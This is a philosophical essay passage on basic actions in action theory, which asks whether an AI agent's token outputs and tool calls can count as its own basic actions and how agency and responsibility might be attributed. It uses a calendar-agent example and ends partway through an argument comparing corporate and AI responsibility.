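# Do AI systems have basic actions? Attributing agency and responsibility through outputs and tool calls

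## What a basic action is

A basic action is something an agent does without doing it by doing something else. A woman turns on a lamp by flipping a switch, and she flips the switch by moving her finger, but she ordinarily doesn't move her finger by doing anything else. Philosophers of action, who also call such actions "primitive" or "base-level", took up the notion in the 1960s because they hoped it would show where a person's conduct begins.

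That point matters when a long chain of events separates an outcome from anyone who might have brought it about. Suppose a firm's AI system writes an email that cancels a standing order, and some weeks later a clinic runs out of gloves. Perhaps the AI system cancelled the order, or the employee who told it to tidy up the accounts did, or the firm, or the company that built the system, or nobody. Tracing causes won't settle which, because all four candidates are among the causes. If the AI system performed a basic action when it produced the email, we have at least a starting point for counting the cancellation as something it did. If it didn't, either some person further back in the chain performed the basic action or there was none.

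Three questions are easily confused here: whether an event was an action, whose action it was, and who is morally responsible for it, in the sense of being a fit target of praise or blame. Ordinary grammar does not distinguish them. "He spilled the coffee" is correct English in all three cases that the American philosopher Donald Davidson describes in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), a collection of papers mostly from the 1960s and 1970s. In the first, a man spills his coffee on purpose. In the second, he means to pour out what he takes to be tea, so spilling the coffee is still his action, though not an intentional one. In the third, someone jiggles his hand, and the spill is not his action at all.

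Acting is neither necessary nor sufficient for responsibility. The man who thought he had tea acted but may deserve no blame. A lecturer who forgets to set her alarm and sleeps through a class does nothing during that hour, yet her students can fairly blame her. Finding a basic action therefore helps to show that somebody acted, and who, but does not by itself show that anybody is to blame.

### The switch and the prowler

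Most of the literature uses the same example, from Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963). A man flips a switch, turns on the light and illuminates the room. Without knowing it, he also alerts a prowler that he is home. Davidson holds that the man did one thing, which the story describes in four ways.

Why bother with descriptions? Because of how reasons work. The man flipped the switch because he wanted the light on. That was plainly not his reason for alerting the prowler, for he had no such reason; he didn't know the prowler was there. If the flipping and the alerting are the same event, then a reason can explain that event only as described in a certain way, and one event can be intentional as a flipping and unintentional as an alerting. (Davidson goes on to claim that nothing is an action unless it is intentional under at least one description. That is a claim about what makes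 something an action, and not about which actions are basic.)

In "Agency" (1971), Davidson retold the story, starting one step earlier, with the movement of the man's finger. The word "by" links the steps in reverse order: the man alerted the prowler by illuminating the room, which he did by turning on the light, which he did by flipping the switch, which he did by moving his finger.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* gives several versions of an old argument that a chain like this has to stop somewhere. If every action required another by which the agent did it, then doing anything would require doing infinitely many things. The agent could also never begin, since there would always be something else to do first. Another version holds that to know what she is doing, an agent has to know how to do the things by which she does it, and that she could not have this knowledge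 unless there were something she knew how to do without doing it by doing something else. Such arguments persuaded most philosophers that there are basic actions, but they agreed much less about what "basic" means.

### From "causes" to "by"

The American philosopher Arthur Danto offered the first definition, in "What We Can Do" (1963) and "Basic Actions" (1965). He started from cases like moving a stone by pushing it, where the pushing is itself an action and causes the stone to move. He defined an action as basic if no other action of the same agent causes it. Raising an arm is normally basic, but an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Action* gives an exception, in which a woman with a paralysed left arm shoves it along with her right. Moving her left arm is not basic, because she does it by moving her right arm, which she moves directly.

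Davidson thought that the causal definition confused an act with the event it causes. When a man closes a door by moving his hand, the movement of his hand causes the door to close, but neither that movement nor anything else he does causes his act of closing the door. In the same way, flipping the switch causes the light to go on, but it does not cause the man to turn on the light. If flipping the switch and turning on the light are the same act, then for one to cause the other, the act would have to cause itself.

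This is a serious problem for the definition, because if no other action of the man's causes his turning on the light, then turning on the light counts as basic, and so does alerting the prowler. Danto wanted only the action at the start of the chain to count as basic, but on his definition they all do. Insisting, against Davidson, that these are distinct acts doesn't help much. When a driver signals a turn by putting an arm out of the window, even someone who counts two acts would not want to say that extending the arm causes the signalling. Given the rules of the road, extending the arm counts as signalling.

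The definition that replaced Danto's keeps the word "by" but does not mention causes. An action is basic if the agent does not perform it by performing another action. Alvin Goldman called this relation between actions the by-relation, and Pfeifer (1989) reports in *Actions and Other Events* that Goldman found it to be asymmetric and irreflexive. Asymmetric means that if John turns on the light by flipping the switch, he does not flip the switch by turning on the light. Irreflexive means that nothing stands in the relation to itself, so John does not turn on the light by turning on the light. With these two features, the relation can put a person's actions in order, with the basic ones at the bottom.

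Pfeifer doubts that "by" orders actions so strictly. "He signalled by raising his arm" and "he raised his arm by signalling" differ in sense, but he argues that both could be true in a suitable context. If he is right, which action counts as basic may depend on the context in which someone asks. This would not refute the definition, but it is a reason to be cautious about using "by" to identify basic actions.

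Apart from odd contexts, the definition has another limitation, which I suspect matters more for unusual candidates such as machines. It distinguishes basic actions from non-basic ones, but not actions from other events. A person doesn't blush by doing something else, and a stone doesn't fall by doing something else, yet blushing and falling are not basic actions, because they are not actions. To show that something is a basic action, one must therefore show that it is an action as well as that it isn't done by doing something else.

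### One act or many

If the man at the switch performed only one act, it is puzzling how the by-relation can apply, since it never holds between a thing and itself. Davidson can reply that "by" adds to a description. "He turned on the light by flipping the switch" describes a single event, first through its result and then more directly. On this reading, "basic" also applies to descriptions. The same event is basic when described as moving a finger and non-basic when described as alerting a prowler.

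Davidson argues for the one-act view with the example of a queen who kills a king by pouring poison in his ear. If moving her hand and killing the king were two acts, she would still have a second act to perform after moving her hand. But she has nothing left to do once she has poured the poison, even though it has yet to take effect. Killing the king is doing something that causes his death, and she did that when she moved her hand. On Davidson's view, all that people ever do is move their bodies, and "the rest is up to nature." In a 1979 note he granted that this wording is misleading out of context, because moving the earth sounds like more than moving one's body.

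So for Davidson all actions are primitive, and all primitive actions are bodily movements. He counts standing fast as a movement, and even mental acts like deciding and computing, though he then sets the mental cases aside as troublesome. He considers two objections in more detail. The first is that moving a finger isn't primitive, because a person does it by contracting muscles and perhaps by making something happen in the brain. Davidson answers that doing something that causes one's finger to move is the same act as moving one's finger. The second is that the primitive action in tying shoelaces seems to include the laces, because most people cannot say how their fingers move when they do it, or make the same movements without laces. Davidson replies that they always know their movement under some description, if only "moving my body in the way required to tie my shoelaces". He admits that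 this description is trivial. It still refers to the bodily movement, though it identifies that movement by its effect.

Goldman's *A Theory of Human Action* (1970) is the main rival. For Goldman, an act is an agent's exemplifying a property at a time, where the property is something like mowing a lawn. Pfeifer puts the resulting test of identity in a notation due to the philosopher Jaegwon Kim. Write [x, P, t] for the event of x's having property P at time t. Then

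[x, P, t] = [y, R, t′] if and only if x = y, P = R and t = t′.

Flipping a switch and turning on a light are different properties, so doing one is a different act from doing the other, even when the agent and the time are the same. The man in the example performed at least four acts, which Goldman arranges in an "act-tree", with lower acts generating higher ones. He calls this relation level-generation and distinguishes four kinds.

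In causal generation, the lower act has an effect, and the higher act consists in causing that effect. Flipping the switch makes the light go on, so it generates the act of turning on the light. Conventional generation depends on a rule, as when extending an arm out of a car window generates signalling for a turn. Simple generation requires only the right circumstances, without a rule or an effect. If George has just jumped six feet, jumping six feet three inches generates the act of outjumping George. The remaining kind, augmentation generation, adds detail about how the agent did something, as when running a mile generates running a mile at eight miles an hour.

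Goldman also defined basic action, and Annette Baier criticised his definition in *Ways and Means* (1972) as part of an approach she rejected. On her account of it, an action is basic if performing it does not depend on knowledge of level-generation. To turn on the light at will, a man has to know that flipping the switch will do it, but he needs no comparable knowledge to move his finger. Baier remarks that this definition is fairly close to Danto's, and that Goldman, like Danto, counts bodily movements as basic.

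Both ways of counting actions have cases that are hard to explain. Suppose Donald shoots Alvin at noon and Alvin dies at midnight. If the shooting is the killing, then Donald killed Alvin twelve hours before Alvin died, which sounds false. Davidson's own test, on which events are identical when they have the same causes and the same effects, raises a similar problem. Pulling the trigger caused the gun to fire, but it sounds wrong to say that killing Alvin caused the gun to fire. Counting by properties also has an odd result. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a man who pumps water at noon while smiling would be doing three separate pumpings.

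The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, whose book *Intention* raised the question before Davidson did, had a good reply to the worry about time: saying that a man married his widow sounds just as odd, but it is true. She was not yet a widow when he married her, just as no one could yet report Donald's shot as a killing when he fired it. This answers much of the temporal objection, but answering the causal one requires more contentious claims about how the word "cause" works in sentences. Others reject the terms of the dispute. In *Agents and Their Actions* (1998), Maria Alvarez and John Hyman deny that actions are events. They also deny that what someone does and that by which he does it are typically one action.

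How we count actions can have legal consequences. Pfeifer quotes the philosopher Monroe Beardsley on a woman in New Jersey who shot her boyfriend outside a bar. She got ten years for manslaughter, seven for possessing a deadly weapon and seven more for possessing it with intent to injure. Beardsley wondered how the two possessions could each deserve a punishment if they were not two actions. The disagreement matters less for finding where conduct begins, because Davidson and Goldman both trace it to the moving finger. They disagree about whether everything above that level is the same act or a series of further acts, and so about whether we must ask separately at each level whose act it was.

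### Causes, plans and tryings

The word "basic" is ambiguous in another way, which the British philosopher Jennifer Hornsby pointed out in her book *Actions* (1980). An action can be basic in the order of causes or in the agent's plan, and it need not be both. Someone asked to tense the muscles of her forearm will probably do it by clenching her fist. Tensing the muscles is causally more basic, since their contraction makes the fingers close. But clenching the fist is more basic in her plan, because that is how she tenses the muscles.

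The standard label for the order of plans is now "teleologically basic", for which Will Small's *Basic Action and Practical Knowledge* cites Hornsby's book. An action is teleologically basic if the agent performs no other action as a means to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a sense that concerns know-how, in which an action is basic if there is no other kind of action by which the agent knows how to do it. Pitching a baseball can be basic in the know-how sense without being teleologically basic. A pitcher may be unable to make the same arm movements except by throwing, so there may be nothing simpler she knows how to do from which she builds the pitch. But moving her arm is still her means of pitching, so the pitch is not teleologically basic.

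Hornsby also proposed that basic actions lie further inside the person than Davidson thought. She relied on his own principle that a person who does one thing by doing another performs a single act. People seem to move their arms by trying to move them. If both are true, moving an arm and trying to move it are the same act, and the arm's rising is an effect of that act, much as the light's going on is an effect of flipping the switch. Paralysis gives the proposal some support. Someone whose fingers have suddenly stopped working can try to move them and find that nothing happens, which suggests that people also try when they succeed but don't notice it because the movement follows.

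According to the older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, "she tried to turn on the light" may mean roughly that she did something directed at turning on the light, such as flipping the switch. On this reading, trying to move an arm is doing something directed at making it move. That could be contracting muscles or, in a paralysed person, only activity in the brain. "Trying" would then describe an act by its goal and leave open what the act consists in, rather than name a special inner event from which every movement starts. The case of paralysis does not decide between these readings, since both allow for an attempt without a movement.

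More recently, some philosophers have questioned whether anything is basic in the agent's plan. Michael Thompson, in a 2008 book, imagines a person who pushes a stone from one point to another. She also intentionally pushes it halfway, and before that a quarter of the way, and so on without end, so there always seems to be a smaller action by which she pushes the stone. Since nearly every action takes time, the argument applies to nearly all of them. It is a serious challenge, but it depends on treating a part of an action as a means to the whole. Someone who pushes a stone across a yard also pushes it across the first inch, but it isn't obvious that she does so as a step in her plan. If parts are not always means, a movement can be endlessly divisible without there being anything else by which she makes it.

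### The accordion effect

We can describe a single action in ways that include more or fewer of its effects. "He moved his finger", "he turned on the light" and "he alerted a prowler" can all describe the same action. Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher of law, named this the accordion effect in 1965. Feinberg spoke of puffing out an action to include an effect. Davidson objects that an event cannot change its length, and that we stretch and squeeze the description while the act stays the same.

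Davidson also noticed that the accordion effect applies only to agents. If Jones swings a bat that strikes a ball, and the ball breaks a window, then Jones struck the ball and broke the window. We also say that the ball broke the window, but for Davidson this is shorthand for saying that its motion caused the breakage, not that the ball performed an action. The difference depends on whether the outcome results from something done intentionally. An officer who presses a button to order tea, and thereby fires a torpedo that sinks the *Bismarck*, has sunk the *Bismarck*. If a wave throws him against the same button, the ship still sinks, but he is not the agent of its sinking.

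The accordion effect is harder to apply when a second person acts in between. If Jones deliberately gets Smith to shoot Clifford, Jones did not shoot Clifford, and Davidson leaves it open whether we should say that Jones killed him. How far blame may extend to an action's consequences is a separate question.

Although Davidson did not write about software, his test bears on the cancelled order. It matters whether the AI system cancelled the order in the way Jones broke the window or in the way the ball did. Ordinary speech will not settle this, because "the AI cancelled the order" is as natural as "the ball broke the window" and may be the same kind of shorthand. Davidson himself considered the test unsatisfactory as a criterion because it works only in some cases and gives no clue to what makes a primitive action an action.

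### The parts of an AI agent

To find a basic action in the email case, we need to know how an AI system "writes" and "sends" an email. The model is a trained network that takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). A sampling step selects one token using those probabilities, the software adds it to the text, and the model computes again. The harness is the software that gives the model its input and handles its output. Some of that output is a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that the harness treats as an instruction to run a program, such as one that sends an email. The harness runs the program and returns the result to the model as further input. Many models also produce reasoning text, often called a chain of thought, before an answer or a tool call. This text may set out a goal and the steps towards it. When a model runs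 in a harness over many steps towards a goal, engineers call it an AI agent, but that doesn't settle whether it is an agent in the same sense as the man at the switch.

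## Which of an AI agent's doings could be basic

A consultant asks an AI agent to tidy her calendar. The model writes 400 tokens of reasoning text about two meetings that clash on Thursday, ending with a plan to drop one of them. It then writes a 30-token tool call containing an address, a subject line and a short message. The harness runs the mail program, which sends a client an email cancelling his Thursday meeting. The consultant has already put this client off twice, and he takes his business elsewhere.

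If an action of the AI system lies somewhere behind this, there are five places to look for it.

| Candidate | Where it happens | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Computing the probabilities for one token | In the model | How likely each possible next token is |
| Sampling that token | In the sampling step | Which token comes next |
| The whole tool call | In the model and the sampling step, by turns | What text the harness receives |
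| Sending the email | In the harness and the mail program | What the client reads |
| Cancelling the meeting | Between the consultant and the client | Whether anyone turns up on Thursday |

The client's departure is his own action, not the system's. At most, the system lost him by cancelling his meeting.

### From token to email

The model does not produce its 430 tokens in one go. Write c for the input it starts with (the consultant's request, the calendar and a description of each tool) and xᵢ for the token in place i. For each place the model computes

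P(xᵢ | c, x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

which is the probability of every possible token given all the text before it.

So the model supplies probabilities and no words. Suppose that after "On Thursday I will" it gives "cancel" a probability of 0.7 and "move" a probability of 0.3. Nothing in the network's output decides between them. The sampling step does, and it has no information about meetings or clients; it would draw from the probabilities for a line of verse in just the same way. Had it drawn "move", the consultant might still have her client. (Operators can also set the sampling step to take the likeliest token every time, which removes the element of chance.)

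The harness checks that the agent may use the mail tool, then runs the call from the consultant's account. It can also block or delay the call. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya, 2026), a survey of how engineers build such systems, describes a shift towards harnesses in which developers set the permitted steps and the points where a human must approve, while the model makes local decisions. Such a harness might have held the email until the consultant had read it.

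The survey also gives a formal description of one round of an AI agent's work, which is coarser than the token-by-token account. At step t the system draws a reasoning trace Z and then a tool action A:

Zₜ ~ P(Zₜ | Mₜ, Oₜ)
Aₜ ~ π(Aₜ | Zₜ, Mₜ)

Here M is the system's memory, O is what it currently observes, π is its rule for choosing actions, and ~ means "drawn from". The environment then changes in response to A and returns feedback for the next round. In the calendar case, Z is the 400 tokens of reasoning text and A is the 30-token call.

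Calling A "the action" doesn't show that a tool call is an action in the way that moving a finger is. The label makes sense for engineers because A is the point at which something outside the text can change, but a thermostat's signal to a boiler also changes something outside the thermostat.

### When earlier tokens cause later ones

We will assume for now that each candidate is an action and that it is the AI system's own. We can then ask which of them would be basic.

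Danto's causal definition makes an action basic if no other action of the same agent causes it. The model computes each token's probabilities from the tokens before it, so its earlier writing is among the causes of its later writing, though how much a given stretch of reasoning text influences the tool call has to be tested by experiment. If writing the reasoning text is an act, then it helped cause the tool call, so the tool call is not basic. Neither is sending the email or cancelling the meeting. Within the reasoning text, only producing the first token is basic, because it was prompted by the consultant's request, which was someone else's act.

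Danto's definition wrongly counted everything the man at the switch did as basic. The AI agent's tokens are separate events, so one can cause the next without anything having to cause itself. The definition therefore works as Danto meant it to, but it excludes nearly everything the agent does.

That isn't a good reason to deny that tool calls are basic, because the same reasoning would rule out most of people's basic actions. Suppose a woman writes "ring the dentist" on a pad at breakfast, reads it at noon and reaches for the phone. Writing the note was an action of hers that helped cause her to reach, but she did not reach by writing the note, so her reaching was still basic. A definition is mistaken if it makes an action derivative whenever an earlier act is among its causes.

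Hornsby's order of causes instead puts the computation lowest, since the probabilities come before the draw and the draw before the finished call, much as the forearm tenses before the fist closes. But a network works through its layers in sequence, each using the results of the one before, so the lowest item would be some arithmetic in the first layer. This is a bit like tracing a wave of the hand to a single nerve impulse, which comes early but is hard to see as something the person did.

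The same doubt applies to the computation as a whole. The system does not compute probabilities by doing something else, but that is not enough to make the computation an action, since people do not blush by doing something else and blushing is not an action. The computation also poorly matches anything one would want to attribute to the system, because it gave some probability to "move" as well as to "cancel" and so did not by itself amount to canceling the meeting. Someone who still wanted to count the computation as part of what the system does could adapt Davidson's answer about brains and fingers, and say that bringing about the computation and writing the token are the same act. "Bringing about the computation" would then be another description of writing the token, rather than a separate candidate for the basic action.

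### What the system would do by doing what

The by-relation rules out the last two candidates. If the system cancelled the meeting, it did so by sending an email, and if it sent an email, it did so by making a tool call. The input even includes a description of this last step, which states that text in a certain format sends a message. Such a chain ends in things the agent is "simply able to do", as Hornsby puts it in *Knowledge and Abilities in Action*.

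Small points out that knowing a Gibson is a martini with an onion in it is useless to someone who cannot mix a martini. Similarly, the tool description would be useless to a system that couldn't already produce text in the required format. The chain therefore naturally ends at the tool call.

*Causing Things and Doing Things* takes a related distinction from the legal theorists Hart and Honoré, who contrast causings with simple doings, which we understand without thinking about causes. "The system lost the client" is clearly about causing something, while "the system wrote a tool call" sounds like a simple doing. But "the printer printed the page" also sounds like a simple doing, so the contrast can't establish that something is an action. At best, it helps to identify which of the things we already accept as actions is basic.

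It would ordinarily be odd to say that the system made the call by writing 400 tokens of reasoning, just as it would be odd to say that a woman moved her finger by making up her mind. Yet some passages of reasoning do look like means. Suppose the calendar says only "Lee", and the system has addresses for two people of that name. In its reasoning text, the system compares their recent messages and concludes that the client is the second Lee. This resembles recalling a name by going through the alphabet, which both causes the name to come to mind and is how one recalls it.

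Philosophers have nearly always assumed that the means one takes constitutes the further action, as raising an arm constitutes voting. In *How to perform a nonbasic action*, Kelley argues that a means can also cause the further action without constituting it, and includes judgment and decision within the scope of agency. The argument is about agency in general, not AI systems. If Kelley is right, the calendar agent might have made its call partly by working out which Lee was meant, and in that run the call would not be basic. If means must constitute the further action, the reasoning text can't be a means of making the call, since it ends before the call begins. On either view, the by-relation is more selective than the causal definition, because an earlier passage would count against the call's being basic only if it was a means of making the call, not merely because it influenced the call.

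### Tokens and tongues

A person says "Thursday" by moving her tongue. Does the system call the tool by emitting tokens in the same way?

The speaker usually doesn't know what her tongue is doing, and she doesn't need to. She may be unable to say whether it touches her teeth at the start of the word. She speaks by moving her tongue if "by" refers only to how the speech comes about, but if it refers to the means she takes, her plan contains no step more basic than saying the word. Hornsby makes the same point about walking. A walker lifts one leg and then the other without relying on knowledge of which comes next. Walking is complex, but she can simply do it. A dancer may even remember every step of a routine from learning it, yet not use that memory while dancing.

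This suggests that a tool call could be basic in the order of plans even though making one takes 30 tokens. But the comparison with the tongue is imperfect, because a token is part of the call, whereas a tongue position isn't part of a word. Writing a word letter by letter is a closer parallel, and it has a kind of complexity that Hornsby finds in making an omelette. The cook finds the eggs and a bowl, breaks the eggs and whisks them. She makes the omelette by doing all of these things, but she doesn't do one of them by doing another, as someone turns on a light by moving a finger. She intends each of them, so we have to look separately for what is basic in each.

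Are the tokens of a tool call separate steps in the system's plan, like the steps of a recipe? The reasoning text might contain the words "email the client and cancel Thursday", but it will rarely mention the opening bracket. If the text is a fair record of the plan, the smallest steps in the plan are calls, or perhaps their main parts, such as the address and the message. But the omission is only weak evidence that the system doesn't plan the bracket, because reasoning text may leave out much that the model represents, just as a person's account of making breakfast leaves out gripping the spoon.

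The lowest item in a plan can also change with the occasion. If the consultant insists that the message begin with the client's initials, the choice of a single token may serve its own aim. Training can have the opposite effect and combine several steps into one. Setiya, whom Small quotes, describes a pianist who at first plays C sharp by making a particular finger movement and, with practice, comes simply to play it. Similarly, a model using a harness with an unfamiliar format might assemble a call piece by piece, following instructions in its input, while a model trained on that format would not need the instructions. The same 30 tokens could then be a series of planned steps for the first model and a single item for the second.

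Even "making a tool call" covers both writing some text and calling a tool. In a harness without a mail tool, the same 30 tokens would be inert text, and in almost any harness they would be inert if a bracket were missing. The system calls the tool by writing the text, much as a driver signals by putting out an arm, and a rule in the software makes writing the text count as calling the tool. Goldman would see two acts here and Davidson one act with two descriptions. The distinction matters when the software applies the rule wrongly, for example if the reasoning text quotes a sample call in order to reject it and a faulty harness runs the sample. The system wrote the words, but it called the tool only in the sense in which someone has bid at an auction when she scratches her ear and the auctioneer takes it for a bid.

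### Where the system ends

So far we have used "the system" vaguely, and the answer depends on what it refers to. If the supposed agent is the model alone, it produces only probabilities, and a few lines of ordinary code outside the network pick each word. The model therefore never writes anything, and the only thing left that it could do is the first candidate in the table, which has the weakest claim to be an action.

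The model and the sampling step together are the smallest unit that produces text. The randomness of sampling probably doesn't matter in itself, since nerve cells are noisy too, and nobody attributes a person's movements to that noise rather than to the person. It would matter more if sampling regularly determined which of two very different courses the agent took, such as keeping a client or dropping him. A person who decided such things by flipping a coin would still be the one who acted, but we would describe her action differently, perhaps as leaving the matter to chance.

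If the agent includes the harness, sending the email might itself be basic. The route from the text of the call to the mail program would then be internal to the agent, like the route from nerve to muscle, and the agent would not have to do anything along the way. But the calendar agent relies on a description of what effect a certain kind of text will have, whereas people need no such instructions to move their fingers. The mail program therefore looks more like an instrument than a limb. This difference would be much smaller for a model trained so thoroughly with one harness that it needed no description.

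### Answers, clicks and robots

A plain text answer involves fewer steps. If the consultant asks when her next meeting is and the system writes "Thursday at three", no program has to run for it to give the answer. The software displays the text, and any further effect depends on her reading it. Writing the answer is the lowest plausible item in the plan, and the system informs her by writing it. When the answer is just "Yes", it may be a single token, in which case we don't need to ask whether writing the token or writing the whole answer is basic.

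Clicking looks more like what people do. Arunkumar and colleagues describe agents that receive screenshots and operate a computer by mouse and keyboard. To cancel Thursday's meeting, such an agent might produce an instruction to click at a point 412 pixels across and 230 down. The harness moves the pointer, the click presses a button, and the calendar program deletes the entry. But the model still produces only text, and the system would press the button by writing that text. The extra layer makes one kind of mistake easier to see. According to the survey, one agent built to fill in web forms sometimes invents the coordinates of small buttons. If the calendar agent acts at all, and it aims for "Reschedule" but hits "Delete", it has deleted the meeting in about the way that Davidson's man spilled coffee he took for tea.

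The reasoning that leads to basic actions requires only that the chain of means end somewhere. As Hornsby points out, nothing in it requires those actions to be bodily. Robots might seem to be the best case because they have bodies and Davidson held that all primitive actions are bodily movements, but it wouldn't follow from this reasoning that a robot has basic actions and an email agent has none.

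Having a body again raises the question of where the system ends. In many designs, a model chooses a movement, such as reaching for a cup, and a separate controller runs the motors. If the controller is part of the agent, reaching may be basic, as it is for us. If not, the agent reaches by issuing a command, which is something like a tool call. Arunkumar and colleagues say the main difficulty for one video-based robotics model is delay, because its processing is too slow for quick reactions. If a model is that slow, another part of the machine must make any small corrections during a reach.

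### Actions without a lowest level

The discussion so far has assumed that there are basic actions. Michael Thompson challenges that assumption with an argument about pushing a stone, which draws on a general view of how we explain what people do. Speaks (2009), in *Naive and sophisticated action theories*, gives an example of the kind Thompson has in mind: "I'm breaking those eggs because I'm making an omelette." Here one action explains another without any mention of beliefs or desires. Thompson thinks that intentional actions always have this structure, so whenever someone does something intentionally, she does something else because she is doing it.

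The stone example is meant to show that every intentional action, however small, has a smaller part that the person does because she is doing the whole. If a curtain hid all but the first half of the stone's path, an onlooker could ask the person pushing it why she was pushing it that far, and the pusher could sensibly answer that she was pushing it to the door. The same is true of the first part of any limb movement. Small points out that the argument also applies to actions that don't involve movement. Someone who waits for a bus from noon until 12:07 has also waited until 12:02, and she did so because she was waiting for the bus.

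Douglas Lavin's "Must There Be Basic Action?" (2013) goes further. As Small presents the argument, behaviour with no inner order of means and ends would not be action at all, because agents relate to their own actions differently from how onlookers do. If you slam your hand on a table and a row of dominoes starts to fall, you watch them fall just as your friend does, and we say that you knocked them down only because you slammed your hand. You did not watch the slam in that way. On a common view of typing, the typist chooses the words and her fingers do the rest. Her intention would then start the process, but she could find out how it was going only by looking or feeling, so she would be a spectator of what was meant to be most directly her own doing.

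Neither philosopher was writing about AI, and applying the stone argument to text has an odd result. A path can be halved forever, but five halvings reduce a 30-token tool call to a single token, and a system can't write the first half of a token. The computation behind the token can be divided further, for example into layers, but an explanation of why the system was computing the twentieth layer would concern how engineers build networks. It would be strained to say that the system was computing that layer because it was cancelling a meeting. So if each token is something the system does for the sake of the call, there is a lowest level after all. Lavin could reply that something with no inner means and ends is not an action, and that a token is therefore at most a piece of one.

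His worry about being a spectator seems to fit language models fairly well. The model processes the text it has already produced in the same way as it processes the consultant's request. If someone else had put the same 400 tokens in the same place, the model would compute the same probabilities for the next token. This looks like learning what one has done by reading about it. But the words "I will email the client" come before the email and may help cause it, whereas the person watching the dominoes plays no part in making them fall.

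### Skill without a plan for the parts

Several philosophers have answered Thompson by denying that the smaller parts are intentional. According to Small, Setiya replies that the person with the stone did not care about the halfway point. She could foresee that the stone would pass through it, but this was not her means, just as the noise of a gun is not a marksman's means of hitting the target. Small is not persuaded by the comparison, because a silencer can remove the noise, but she could not reach the door without crossing the ground in between.

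Hornsby gives a better answer in *Basic Activity*, based on what the woman needed to know. If someone had told her beforehand to push the stone to a randomly chosen spot on its path, she would have had to ask where the spot was. She needed no such information to do what she did, so she did not intentionally push the stone there. Hornsby also denies that arbitrary stretches of activity are actions. If we filmed a man called Jones buttering toast, we could cut the film anywhere and get as many stretches as we liked, but we would learn from the cuts only when someone stopped the projector, not what Jones did. An observer interested in technique would see the knife go along the toast, back to the butter and along the toast again. Jones just buttered the toast, and he didn't have to do those things one after another as separate intentional acts.

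An engineer who reads the log of a tool call is in the same position as that observer. She sees a real sequence of a bracket, a name, a colon and an address, but it doesn't follow that the system took a series of steps, any more than it does for Jones. In another of Hornsby's examples, Clare goes for a run with no distance in mind, notices after a quarter of a mile that the track has markers, and decides to run a mile. She runs the mile intentionally, but she did not run the first quarter because she was running a mile. Similarly, if the idea of cancelling appears only halfway through the reasoning text, the system did not write the earlier half in order to cancel anything. This is one more reason not to trace the cancellation back to the first token.

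The appeal to skill has a weakness, though, which machines make more obvious. Small complains that words like "skill" and "thoughtful exercise" may only name what we don't yet understand. A dishwasher also completes a complicated routine without planning its parts, so the lack of a detailed plan can't explain why Jones's buttering is a skilled act and the dishwasher's cycle is a mere process.

Small's own solution is that the parts of a basic action can serve a purpose without being separate steps. A beginner learning to turn on skis puts together movements that she understands one at a time. An expert also extends her legs and shifts her weight in order to turn, but she understands these movements only as parts of the turn. Her turn is basic because she needs no further instructions to make it, yet it still contains means and ends. She shows that she understands the parts when she exaggerates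 one to teach a friend, practises it for an hour, or gets it wrong on purpose to let the friend win a race.

We could look for something similar in an AI agent by asking it to produce a faulty tool call with the fault in a place we name, to repair one field and leave the others alone, or to show a beginner how the format works. Language models can often do this sort of thing. This would be some evidence that they handle the parts of a call as parts of a call, and more evidence than we could get from a simple machine such as a dishwasher. It would not satisfy Small, who also requires the skill to be an exercise of practical reason, but it would remove one reason for thinking that the call is too mechanical to be basic.

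### Starting from the whole

If Thompson and Lavin are right, we have to start from a larger undertaking and attribute its parts to the agent because they belong to that undertaking. We can't find a lowest action and work upwards. The system filled in the address because it was emailing the client, it was emailing the client because it was cancelling the meeting, and it was cancelling the meeting because it was tidying the calendar. But it was the consultant who wanted a tidy calendar, so we couldn't say that the cancellation was the system's doing until we had settled whether the purpose uniting these steps was in any sense the system's own. If we look for a basic action instead, we can postpone that question, at least until we know what produced the tool call.

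Ferreira (2026) makes a roughly similar proposal for AI. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theoretical paper from a company developing such systems, holds that we infer agency from patterns of behaviour over time. Its unit is the "behavioral episode", a period in which a system notices something, weighs it up, and acts, asks, waits or deliberately refrains. Ferreira does not discuss basic action, but the proposal shows what we might base attribution on instead. We would look at whether the calendar agent checked for other clashes, tried again when an email bounced, and stopped when the week was in order.

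This approach treats stray outputs differently. Suppose the agent deletes a birthday reminder in the middle of its work, and nothing before or after shows a reason for it. If tool calls are basic actions, the deletion can count as the system's act, even if a pointless one. But someone who begins from the episode may class it with twitches and slips, because it isn't part of anything larger.

Episodes also need boundaries, and something other than the system may set them. Hornsby allows that a stretch of activity is a genuine unit when it runs from Jones's starting to butter the toast to his finishing or stopping, but not when its limits are the moments when someone switched the projector on and off. Many runs end because the model produces an end-of-turn token, which is at least something like finishing. Others end because they reach the harness's length limit. Suppose the calendar agent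 meant to send two emails, one calling off Thursday's meeting and another offering Friday, and the harness cut it off after the first. If we go by its last tool call, the system cancelled a meeting, but if we go by the undertaking that the call belonged to, it was rescheduling one and didn't finish.

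## The view that an AI system acts directly, not through other agents

Even if writing the tool call is the lowest step in what the calendar agent does, that step could still be someone else's action. When a company signs a lease, for example, the lowest step is moving a pen, and an officer of the company does that. One argument that AI systems have actions of their own starts from the premise that, unlike a company, which can act only if some person does something, an AI system can act without anyone else acting.

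Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, use this contrast to answer writers who defend blaming or punishing robots on the ground that we already blame and punish corporations, not to prove that machines act. Gabriel Hallevy, for instance, had argued that if criminal law applies to something as abstract as a corporation, exempting AI systems would be unreasonable. Bhargava and Velasquez reply that anything can be treated as responsible in law, and that pigs, rats and snails have been prosecuted in the past. They think the case for the moral responsibility of corporations doesn't carry over to AI.

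### The argument and the mortgage example

Their reasoning runs roughly as follows.

1. A corporation consists of people, and it can do something only if some of those people do something.
2. An AI system does not consist of agents, and once its programmers have finished, it can do things without any other agent's doing anything.
3. When a corporation seems to have done wrong, either some of the people who brought the wrong about are morally responsible for it, or none of them is.
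4. If some of them are, the corporation has an excuse, because it had no control over what they made it do.
5. If none of them is, we still can't conclude that the corporation is responsible. It may not have performed the act, and if it did, it may have an excuse.
6. So even if corporations have beliefs and intentions, that doesn't entitle us to blame a corporation for a particular wrong (from 1, 3, 4 and 5).
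7. The obstacles in 4 and 5 come from acting through people, so AI systems do not face them (from 2).
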